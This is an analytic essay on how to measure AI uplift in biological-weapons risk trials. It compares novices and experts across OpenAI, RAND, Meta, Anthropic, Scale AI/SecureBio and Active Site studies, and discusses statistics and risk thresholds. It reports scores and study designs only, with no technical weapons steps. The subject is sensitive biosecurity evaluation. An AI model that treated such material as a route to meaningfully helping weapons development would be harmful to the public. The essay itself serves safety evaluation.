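Marcus comes close to this mistake in his critique of the trial. He concludes that experts "really do seem to be helped" by GPT-4 and that the non-experts are less of a worry because few of them reached the threshold of 8 out of 10. The threshold is a fair way to judge who might become dangerous, but it is weak evidence of who gains more, because people who start far below it can improve a good deal without reaching it. One of his readers went further, writing that experts had gained more than amateurs, as he would expect from coding.

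Marcus's proposed reanalyses would not test whether experts and students differ either. He suggests collapsing all accuracy scores into a single t-test, and quotes a colleague who recommends an analysis of covariance, which compares the arms after adjusting for other variables. The colleague was almost certain that this would show a significant benefit, because nine of the ten comparisons between arms went in the same direction. Both analyses would test whether GPT-4 helped people on average, which is the question Marcus thinks OpenAI botched. He is probably right that it did help. He also wants a follow-up with more experts and one preregistered test, which researchers register publicly before collecting data. That would give a better estimate of the experts' uplift, but without new students it could not show that experts gain more. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him in public.

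OpenAI found no significant uplift in either cohort after its correction, but that also doesn't show that the cohorts responded alike. They may have, but an interval from −0.94 to 2.20 leaves room for large differences in both directions.

### What a pooled effect hides

If an LLM raises novices' scores by 2 points and does nothing for experts, a trial with equal numbers of each will report a pooled effect of 1 point, which is wrong for both groups. If the LLM raises novices' scores by 2 points but lowers experts' scores by 1 point, perhaps because experts trust it over their own better answers, a trial with two experts for every novice will report no effect. A reader could reasonably conclude that the LLM makes no difference, even though it changed both groups' scores.

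The pooled effect also depends on the mix of experts and students recruited. OpenAI's uplifts for the two groups average 0.57 with equal cohorts, but would average 0.31 with nine students for every expert and 0.82 with nine experts for every student. The uplift within each group would be the same in all three cases.

The mix of participants depends a lot on who is easy to recruit. Most of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed found participants through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Researchers studying misuse cannot recruit the people they are interested in, so they use students and professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues also note that policy decisions often depend more on rare behaviour than on averages. Readers can work out the average uplift for whatever population concerns them if a report gives the uplift for each group, but not if it gives only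 the pooled effect.

Pooling can also distort the estimate if the arms contain different shares of experts. Suppose experts score 3 points higher than students without AI, and 60% of the AI arm but only 40% of the control arm happen to be experts. The AI arm will score 0.6 points higher even if the AI has no effect. OpenAI avoided this by randomising experts and students separately.

The pooled effect is still useful. It has a smaller standard error than either group's own result, and if the uplift is about the same in both groups, it is a better estimate for each. But a trial too small to measure the interaction can't show whether the uplift is similar.

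### Points, ratios and odds

Researchers can measure pass-or-fail results on scales other than percentage points and ratios, and the choice of scale can determine which group seems to gain more. Suppose 5% of novices and 40% of experts complete a task with the internet alone, and 17% and 60% do so with the internet and an LLM. Experts gain more in percentage points (20 versus 12), but novices gain more as a ratio (3.4 times versus 1.5 times).

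| | Novices | Experts | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 12 | 20 | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.4 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 2.3 | Novices |
| Proportional fall in failures | 13% | 33% | Experts |

The odds are the number of successes per failure, and logistic regression, the standard method for pass-or-fail outcomes, works with their logarithm. Fitting the interaction model to these figures would give a positive d with ordinary regression, 8 percentage points in the experts' favour, but a negative d with logistic regression. In a 2017 post on Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn discusses an economics paper's warning that the sign of an interaction estimate in a logistic regression need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome.

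The right scale depends on the purpose. To estimate how many more people could do something, a government should multiply each group's percentage-point gain by the number of people in the group. With 1,000 novices and 100 experts, the LLM in the example would add 120 successful novices and 20 successful experts, although the experts' success rate rose more in percentage points. Ratios help show how far the LLM makes up for missing knowledge, but they are unstable when the starting rate is very low, because one extra success in the control arm can halve them. The choice matters less when one group gains and the other loses, because both scales then show the same group benefiting.

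OpenAI's scoring rule, which voided later steps if a preliminary step was missed, can also distort the interaction. If GPT-4 teaches an expert and a student the same late step, the expert, who already had the preliminary steps right, gains a point, while the student, who missed one of them, gains nothing. Both have learned the same amount, but the interaction in points favours the expert. The rule could also favour the student, if GPT-4 supplied the missing early step and so unlocked several points. OpenAI could check for this distortion by scoring the steps separately and repeating the comparison.

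### False subgroup findings and how to avoid them

A pooled effect can hide differences between participants, but splitting them by every recorded trait can produce false positives. Uplift trials usually record traits such as education, age, laboratory experience and how often people use chatbots. If none of ten such traits affected the uplift and the tests were independent, a researcher who tested all ten at the 5% level would still have a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant moderator.

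Gelman calls interactions the "escape valve" of weak research because they let researchers claim a finding when the main effect is missing. His examples include studies reporting that the menstrual cycle's effect on women's political attitudes depended on whether they had a partner. Data Colada illustrates the problem with an invented researcher who gets p = 0.14, then splits the sample at the median of the fathers' ages and gets p = 0.048.

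Low power makes the problem worse. Suppose one in five of the traits that researchers test really changes the uplift, and their trials have a 12% chance of detecting it, as OpenAI's had for a gap of 0.63. At a 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests would produce 24 true findings and 40 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the significant findings would be false, and the true ones would overstate the size of the effect.

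The best protection against choosing a split after seeing the results is for researchers to write down before the trial which moderator they will test, how they will measure it and which group they expect to gain more. OpenAI recruited two cohorts to study expertise, so it chose that split in advance. But its report doesn't predict which cohort would gain more, and either result would have seemed reasonable in hindsight. When researchers measure skill on a continuous scale, such as a score on a search test, they should put the whole score into the regression. Splitting participants into high and low groups, for example at the median, treats someone just above the cut the same as the best searcher in the trial and lets researchers choose where to cut.

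Recruitment should also be balanced. If OpenAI had recruited 10 experts and 90 students, the standard error of the interaction would have been 1.33 instead of 0.80, with the same 100 people. This is a reason not to rely on whatever mix of skill volunteers happen to have, since a trial with a handful of experts can provide almost no information about how they differ from students.

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend ways to handle differences in AI skill, including screening at recruitment, randomising within levels of experience and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These methods keep skill from distorting the pooled effect, but they do not show whether skill changes the uplift. A regression that includes expertise (c) but leaves out the interaction (d) assumes that everyone gains the same amount. To find out who gains more, researchers have to include d and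 report it with its interval, whether or not it is significant. In a trial the size of OpenAI's, the interval will usually be more informative than the significance test.

Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting one average and trusting each group's own estimate. It assumes that the groups' true uplifts differ by some typical amount, and it pulls each estimate towards the average, further when the estimate is noisy. Suppose that true uplifts typically vary between groups by 0.4 points around their average. The fraction of each cohort's distance from the average that survives is then

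0.4² / (0.4² + 0.57²) = 1/3

so the experts' estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.67 and the students' rises from 0.25 to 0.46. The gap shrinks from 0.63 to 0.21. The weakness of the method is that two cohorts carry very little information about how much uplifts vary between groups, so the 0.4 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A sensible analyst would report the answer for several values.

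The method works better with more groups or more tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a Bayesian model to combine its laboratory tasks, and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Its participants were all novices, so it could not estimate how uplift varies with expertise. Several trials could estimate this together if they used the same tasks and gave every cohort the same model. Thirteen trials the size of OpenAI's would provide the 1,264 people needed to detect a gap of 0.63 points. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed want organisations to build shared task libraries, partly to spread the cost.

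## RAND, Meta and Anthropic trials with participants of different backgrounds

RAND, Meta and Anthropic have also run uplift trials with people of different backgrounds. Their tasks and models differed from OpenAI's and from one another's, so pooling the results would not give a better estimate of how expertise changes uplift. None of the three has published its own estimate. RAND had no control team for its least experienced participants, Meta recruited at two skill levels but did not publish a comparison, and Anthropic seems to have tested novices and experts in separate trials.

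### Teams with and without biologists

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". RAND did not name the two models, which were available in the summer of 2023. It called these 12 teams the red cells.

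Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts scored its operational feasibility on the same scale. The judges then met to discuss their disagreements and scored the plans again. A plan's overall viability score was the square root of the product of its two feasibility scores, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak on the other scored low.

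Red cells with an LLM averaged 3.30 and those with only the internet averaged 3.52, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

The red cells can't show how expertise changes uplift, because RAND aimed for the same mixture in each: a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with LLM experience. RAND therefore added three teams with different backgrounds. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs. A "black" cell had a lot of experience with LLMs but none in biology or operations. All three worked on the third scenario, where the viability scores were:

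| Team | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | no team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | no team | no team | 5.24 |

No crimson team worked with only the internet, so nobody can calculate the crimson teams' uplift or compare it with the red teams'. Mouton and colleagues compared the crimson teams with the internet-only red team and found that they scored 1.45 and 2.32 points lower, but those teams differed in both background and LLM access. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much worse the crimson teams would have done without an LLM.

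No score can be below 1, so the LLMs can have added at most 1.12 points for the crimson team with LLM A and 0.25 points for the one with LLM B. The 0.25 is uncertain because RAND's figures for that team are inconsistent. Its scores of 3.00 for biology and 1.25 for operations would give a viability of 1.94, not the reported 1.25.

Even the finding that crimson teams did worse is uncertain. They averaged 1.69, while the eight red cells with an LLM averaged 3.30, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. A t-test on the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.07 and doesn't account for the third scenario being one of the harder ones. The scores also don't follow expertise in a simple way. With LLM A, the crimson team scored slightly higher than the red team on biology (1.50 against 1.25) but lower on operations, the only field in which it had experience.

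The black cell's 5.24 was the highest of all 15 scores. However, only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion, a step that lowered the other teams' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. A similar drop would put the black cell second. RAND had added this team to test AI skill because the other teams were struggling to get useful help from the LLMs. After reading the team's chat logs and talking to its members, the researchers attributed its biology score to careful reading of academic papers and concluded that its skill with LLMs had made no difference.

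If they are right, this is the trial's only evidence about search skill. Three people without biology experience found and understood enough of the literature to beat nearly every team that was meant to include a biologist. But this was one team, and RAND did not measure its members' search skill, so the result is only a reason to measure it in a larger trial.

The chat logs and debriefs also help explain why the red cells gained nothing. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking the answers. One team that was pleased with LLM B and felt it had the information it needed got the lowest score of any red cell.

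Mouton and colleagues concluded that team make-up affected scores more than LLM access did. They put the smallest difference their sample could detect at about 1 point. By their figures, that is the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant, so a true uplift of 1 point would have reached significance only about half the time. An 80% chance would have required a true uplift of about 1.4 points. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take 120 teams, ten times as many as they had. By Gelman's rule, detecting an interaction of that size would take about 480 teams, each working up to 240 person-hours.

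Meta's design was better suited to the question. For the trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put participants in pairs of the same skill level, low or moderate. Low-skill participants had no formal training, while moderate-skill participants had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each pair had six hours to write a fictional plan for a biological or chemical scenario, using the internet with or without Llama 3. With control pairs at both skill levels, Meta could have calculated the uplift at each level and the difference between them.

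It reported no significant uplift overall. It mentions breakdowns only by model size and by whether the scenario was chemical or biological, so we can't tell whether low-skill pairs gained more than moderate-skill ones. Results for the moderate-skill group would also have been hard to interpret, because "science or operations" combines biologists with people whose experience was unrelated to biology.

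Meta also connected Llama 3 to web search and tools for running code, and loaded it with hundreds of relevant scientific papers found by keyword search. The control pairs had to find such papers themselves. Any uplift would therefore have come from both the model and the papers, and the papers would probably have been most helpful to pairs who were poor at searching.

### Anthropic's move from novices to PhD biologists

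Anthropic seems to have published more of these trials than any other developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with one. It omitted earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta, probably because the comparison covered recent models.

In 2024, Anthropic described "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report the method or the statistical significance, as Peppin and colleagues point out. In March 2025, it reported that novices planned somewhat better with Claude, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

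The trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, is better documented. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Participants came through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contract workers to AI developers. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out enough uplift to reach its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), so it released Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level.

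With about nine people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift only if the uplift is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. That may be acceptable for a company looking for a very large effect, but the groups are far too small to split by background.

Later trials recruited people with more training. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology protocol as those with the internet alone. In February 2026, Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, one on virology protocols and one on creative work in biology. In April 2026, it ran two more for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology and one based on a catastrophic scenario. The participants were again PhD-level biologists, 33 of them by one count.

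According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, the control arm in the virology trial had a mean score of 0.27 out of 1. The highest mean was 0.68, for a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", in which participants presumably used the model as an agent that carries out steps itself. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6.

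A gain of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large. The experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, about a tenth of its range. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the models improved a lot between the two trials, but it is evidence against the idea that PhD biologists have little to gain from AI. The control group scored only 0.27, which left plenty of room for improvement. A doctorate covers a small part of biology, so PhDs may need nearly as much help as students on a demanding task outside their specialty.

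None of these trials appears to have given novices and experts the same task and the same model. Comparing the March 2025 novices with the April 2026 PhDs would mix the effect of expertise with the effect of a year of progress in AI.

Anthropic announced its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from a planning exercise in which teams, some of them specialists, used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

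These numbers are based on what people believe they could have done without the model. The results Mowshowitz quotes include no team that worked without it, so they can't be used to measure uplift as the earlier trials did. A team of specialists wrote the best report, as we would expect if experts get furthest with AI, but they might also have written the best one with only the internet.

### Risk thresholds that depend on who gets help

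Anthropic's change of participants is easier to understand given its risk thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back. Both Anthropic and OpenAI define these thresholds partly by the skill of the person the model helps. OpenAI's definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's come from the summary it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

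| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | CB-2: functionally replaces the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons |

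The lower thresholds, High and CB-1, are nearly the same. Both concern people with some knowledge, and OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background. OpenAI's biology students fit that description better than people who have never studied science, so a null result among complete beginners would not show that a model is below either threshold.

The higher thresholds require trials to measure different things. In the regression from the first section, b is the novices' uplift, c is the experts' lead without AI, and d is the interaction. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether AI enables experts to do something new, so the relevant uplift is b + d. Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether AI can substitute for expertise, so the relevant test is whether b is at least as large as c, meaning that less skilled people with AI at least match experts with only the internet. In the invented example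 from that section, b was 2, c was 3 and d was −1, so the AI would help experts by 1 point but would not replace them. For CB-2, the less skilled people would be ordinary biologists and the experts would be the few specialists who could develop something new.

Answering the CB-2 question requires a comparison group of top specialists with only the internet, so an uplift trial with PhDs in both arms isn't enough by itself. Such specialists are hard to recruit because there are few of them.

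Anthropic's judgements show how the two ideas can differ. In June 2026 Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who can presumably hire trained people, but still placed it below CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". At that time it summarised CB-2 as concerning the synthesis of novel weapons. It then updated the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), and its September summaries stress expertise. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model's failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise" (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026).

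MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the CB-2 question as whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to involve third parties. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have met that threshold.

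### Whether to test novices or experts

Researchers with limited budgets disagree about whether to recruit novices or experts. The main argument for novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million, novice or expert, would try to kill a great many people if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. AI would then have to raise an expert's chance of success 1,500 times as much as a novice's for helping experts to add as much risk as helping novices.

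The usual reply is that the two groups may not be equally willing, and that a novice's chance may hardly rise. Some past attackers were trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and investigators believe that a senior US government biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. In September 2026, the CBS News article *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support such work. These few cases show that trained people sometimes try, but not how often.

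At a ratio of 1,500, if AI raised an expert's chance by 10 percentage points, it would need to raise a novice's by only about 0.007 points to add the same risk. No trial with a few hundred people could measure an increase that small, so a null result among novices does not show that researchers should study experts instead or that novices are safe to ignore. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant gain in completing its core tasks, which is compatible with an increase many times larger than 0.007 points.

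Advocates of testing experts also argue that people who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer should be able to use a new model's abilities before novices can. On this view, expert uplift is an early warning, and by the time a trial finds that novices succeed, trained people will have had the same help for years.

These trials leave open whether experts gain more from AI than novices do, but experts could reach a dangerous level of ability first even if they gained less. In the invented example, AI raises novices from 3 to 5 and experts from 6 to 7. If success requires 7, only the experts succeed, although the novices gained twice as much. To give early warning, researchers need to know how close each group is to success as well as how much AI helps it.

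The argument from timing also has a weakness. An expert who could already succeed without AI has nothing to gain from it, and there may be few experts who are just short of success. In practice, AI may help most when people have a first degree or experience in a neighbouring field but lack one or two pieces of knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo may be an example, since Mouton and colleagues attribute its failure with botulinum toxin to a poor understanding of the bacterium, despite its members' education. OpenAI's students and Meta's moderate-skill pairs are closer to this group than complete beginners or PhDs are.

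Testing experts is also harder because they vary so much. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, and with small groups, chance can easily put the better ones in one arm. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves, so that most differences between people don't affect the result. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and another of similar difficulty with both the internet and AI, and half would start with AI.

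For the same precision, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as an ordinary one, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. This holds for both the pooled effect and the interaction between experts and novices. If ρ is 0.5, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many people, so detecting a gap like the one in OpenAI's study, at the assumed standard deviation of 2, would take 316 people instead of 1,264.

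The design works only if the tasks are equally hard and people don't carry over what they learned. Someone who starts with AI may pick up methods or vocabulary from it that also help on the internet-only task. That would make the measured uplift too small, and the error may differ between novices and experts because novices have more to learn. Researchers can check for this by comparing people who started with AI to people who started without it, but the check has little statistical power in a small trial.

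As of November 2026, no published wet-lab trial appears to have compared experts using AI with experts using only the internet. The PhD biologists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's trials produced written answers and protocols, and the laboratory trials recruited novices. The argument for testing experts first therefore depends on written work, where practical skill matters little. In a laboratory, experts might gain more from AI because they can carry out what a model suggests, or less because they already know how to do the steps that novices find hardest.

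## Novices with AI against experts with search in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

In OpenAI's trial, students with GPT-4 matched experts who had only the internet on two of the five tasks. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, made the same comparison on more tests. In their study, which Zhang published in February 2026, novices with LLMs outscored experts with only search on three of the four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that had expert scores. No experts had an LLM, so the study measures how far AI makes up for missing expertise but can't show whether novices or experts gain more.

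### Two groups of novices

Ten participants came from outside science, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, switching between the AI arm and the control arm from one task to the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to one arm, and most did a single coding task from the remaining two benchmarks. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for one multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest coding task.

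People in the AI arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 37.5% of tasks they used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web by itself and writes a report, so the AI did much of the searching as well as the reading. All of these models date from 2025, and later ones are much stronger.

The ten people who switched arms, much as in a crossover trial, may have used what they learned from the LLMs on later questions they answered without them. Ten is also a small sample of novices, and these ten were not quite typical. Some participants in the study had experience testing and prompting LLMs, and most of those who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers.

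The study can't show whether a scientific background changes a novice's uplift, because the two groups took different tests. If the programmers gained more, the coding tasks could be the reason.

### What the figure of 4.16 means

Novices with LLMs were about three and a half times as accurate as control participants in Zhang's study. The paper describes them as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Control participants answered about 5% of questions correctly after statistical adjustment, which is 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18% accuracy, which fits the paper's figure of "over 17%". The interval corresponds to accuracies from 12% to 27%.

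The odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of accuracies more when people start with higher accuracy. Experts who started at 22% and had the same odds ratio would reach 54%, about two and a half times where they started.

Novices with LLMs did better than controls on seven of the eight benchmarks. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

### Scores against the experts

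Zhang gives expert scores in the text for three benchmarks, all of which test practical laboratory knowledge. The experts could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

| Test | Novices with search | Novices with AI | Experts with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | below 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.325 |

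On the virology test, experts led novices by 0.171 when both had only search, and AI raised the novices' score by 0.226. On the pathogen test, the experts' lead was 0.206 and the novices' gain from AI was 0.309. In the regression from the first section, b is larger than c on both tests, so AI more than made up for the expertise the novices lacked. On the molecular biology test, AI closed only part of the gap.

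The novices without AI scored 0.051, which is not far above guessing. Each question asks for every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10, and guessing would find the full set 6% of the time for a list of 4 and 0.1% of the time for a list of 10. The researchers also counted how many changes would turn each answer into the correct one, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Novices with AI also did better on all three tests by this measure, so the near-guessing scores don't explain the uplift.

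The study gives much better evidence that AI helped the novices than that it made them better than the experts. If each arm answered each question once, the score of 0.277 for novices with AI on the virology test is based on about 60 answers and has a standard error of about 0.06. Their lead over the experts on that test is 0.055, which is less than one standard error, even ignoring the uncertainty in the experts' score. On the pathogen test their lead is about 1.3 standard errors, and on the molecular biology test the experts lead by about one. By contrast, the uplift of 0.226 over novices with search is about 3.5 standard errors. These standard errors are probably too small, because the answers came from only ten people.

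Experts also spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices could spend 90. Novices with search hardly improved with more time, but novices with AI improved on most benchmarks, including the pathogen test, and Scale AI notes in its summary that the advantage of having an LLM often grew with time. Some of the novices' lead over the experts may therefore come from the longer limit. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could check this by comparing the experts with the novices' 30-minute answers, when the two groups had spent nearly equal time.

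The coding tasks allow a comparison with equal time limits. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python. The biologists had no AI and up to five hours per task, the same limit as the novices. On the task with the largest uplift, 12 experts averaged 0.33, compared with 0.167 for novices with search and 0.778 for novices with AI. Liu and colleagues corrected the experts' simple syntax errors and left out two unfinished submissions, which would tend to raise the experts' average. The experts were also a separate sample, and some details of the task or its scoring may have differed.

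On another coding task, which required a new method instead of a documented one, novices scored zero in both arms while 13 experts averaged 0.22. AI does not seem to have closed any of that gap. The task may have been too hard for novices to show any progress, or the models may have refused to help.

### The missing group of experts with AI

These results don't show whether AI helps novices more than experts, because nobody measured how experts score with AI. The interaction effect, d, is therefore unknown.

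The table shows what experts would have to score with AI to gain as much as the novices. On the virology test they would need 0.222 + 0.226 = 0.448. According to TIME, o3 scored 43.8% on this test without any human help, so experts would have to do slightly better than someone who copied its answers, which seems possible if they can spot some of its mistakes. On the pathogen test they would need 0.619, while the models averaged 0.411 on their own, so experts would have to add a great deal. If gains are measured as ratios, experts could not match the novices on either test even with a perfect score, because the novices' scores rose about fivefold and fourfold.

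Adding an expert AI group of the same size would not have settled the question. With 60 virology answers from each of the four groups, the interaction effect would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in uplift between novices and experts only if that difference were about 0.30. That is more than the uplift the novices got from AI.

Leaving this group out made sense because the researchers were asking whether untrained people with an LLM can reach expert level.

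### The task that came with its key paper

The only benchmark without an uplift was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task. The control arm averaged 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, a difference that was not significant. Unlike the other tasks, this one began by giving both arms the scientific paper the work depended on and up to two hours to read it. Zhang suggests that this turned a search problem into a reading problem and so removed most of the LLM's advantage over internet search.

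If an LLM helps mainly by finding the right source, it should help poor searchers most and help little once people have the source. When the researchers tested the models alone, without giving them the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. One control participant also wrote that an LLM seemed less necessary on this task because there was little information to retrieve.

A fault in the instructions can't explain why the large uplift on other benchmarks disappeared on this task. The version for human participants left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the last of the task's six parts. Both arms received the same instructions, and the graders marked everyone on the other seven criteria, so the fault did not favour the control arm. It could still have hidden an uplift if AI would have helped with the missing section. But even if the AI arm had won all three marks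 and the controls none, its average would have risen by only about 0.3/6 = 0.05, assuming the six parts count equally. That is just enough to close the gap of 0.048. The fault matters more for the comparison between people and models alone, because the graders marked the models on all ten criteria.

Chance is a more serious alternative explanation. About 15 people did the task, or seven or eight per arm if they divided evenly. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −0.3 to 0.2. A true uplift as large as the one on the virology test would fall only just outside that interval. The researchers also list model refusals as a limitation of this benchmark, and refusals would have lowered scores only in the AI arm.

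The AI arm did better on one part and the controls did better on three. This looks more like noise, or like an LLM sometimes leading people away from a source they already had, than like the paper merely cancelling the AI arm's advantage. Participants across the study also rated conceptual explanations as the most useful help more often than information retrieval (35% against 25%). An LLM can explain a paper to someone who already has it, so some uplift should have remained.

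Zhang's explanation is plausible but untested, since this task differed from the others in length and scoring as well as in access to the paper. Researchers could test it by giving the paper to a random half of each arm. If the LLM helps by finding sources, the uplift should be large among people without the paper and small among people with it.

### Novices who did worse than the models

Models alone often outscored the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the novices with AI averaged 0.253 and a model alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, the scores were 0.422 and 0.633.

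Part of the gap arises because Zhang often uses the best model on each benchmark for comparison, which participants could not have identified in advance. On the pathogen test, the novices scored 0.413, almost the same as the models' average of 0.411.

The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by 0.278 to 0.211. Zhang takes this as a sign that working back and forth with an LLM is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak, because the study used only 18 of the exam's questions and the lead amounts to about one question. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this test early because a few participants had found the questions posted online in full.

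Novices apparently trusted the models too little. In their notes, 83% of those with AI described checking a model's output, and about half expressed doubt when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, since participants chose how much to defer, and it holds for tests on which the models did better than the participants. Novices were also overconfident in their answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and the control group about 35%.

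The novices' uplift depended on their skill with AI as well as on the models. On the molecular biology test, experts scored 0.325 and beat the novices with AI, but a novice who submitted the better model's answers unchanged would have scored about 0.49. On the virology test, novices who copied o3's answers would have gained about 0.39, and experts would need to score about 0.61 with AI to gain as much.

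Experts using the model might succeed by rejecting its mistakes, or fall short by overruling it when it was right. The study does not show which is more likely. Scale AI's conclusion that risk depends on how effectively people work with LLMs is reasonable, but the study did not measure how much, because the researchers did not test participants' AI skill beforehand.

Newer models make such tests less useful for this purpose. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that models now score close to the maximum. Anyone can do well on a saturated test by copying the model's answers, so novices will gain more than experts simply because they start lower. Copying helps less with tasks that people must carry out by hand. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the 2025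 laboratory trial, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

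## The Active Site laboratory trial and its subgroup tests

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial in which novices did hands-on laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whereas those in the Scale AI and SecureBio study only answered questions and wrote code. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Access to LLMs did not significantly change how many novices finished the main sequence of tasks. The researchers also tested whether the benefit depended on reasoning ability, earlier experience of biology or LLMs, or how much people searched YouTube. None of these tests gave a significant result, but the trial was so small, and its participants so similar, that this is little evidence that these factors don't matter.

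### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

All participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only control arm and 77 to an AI arm, which could use the web and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They blocked AI tools for the control arm, and only four people in it later admitted to using any. Participants received goals but no protocols, equipment training or help with the science. They had to choose their materials from a list that included some they did not need. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which arm they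 came from.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
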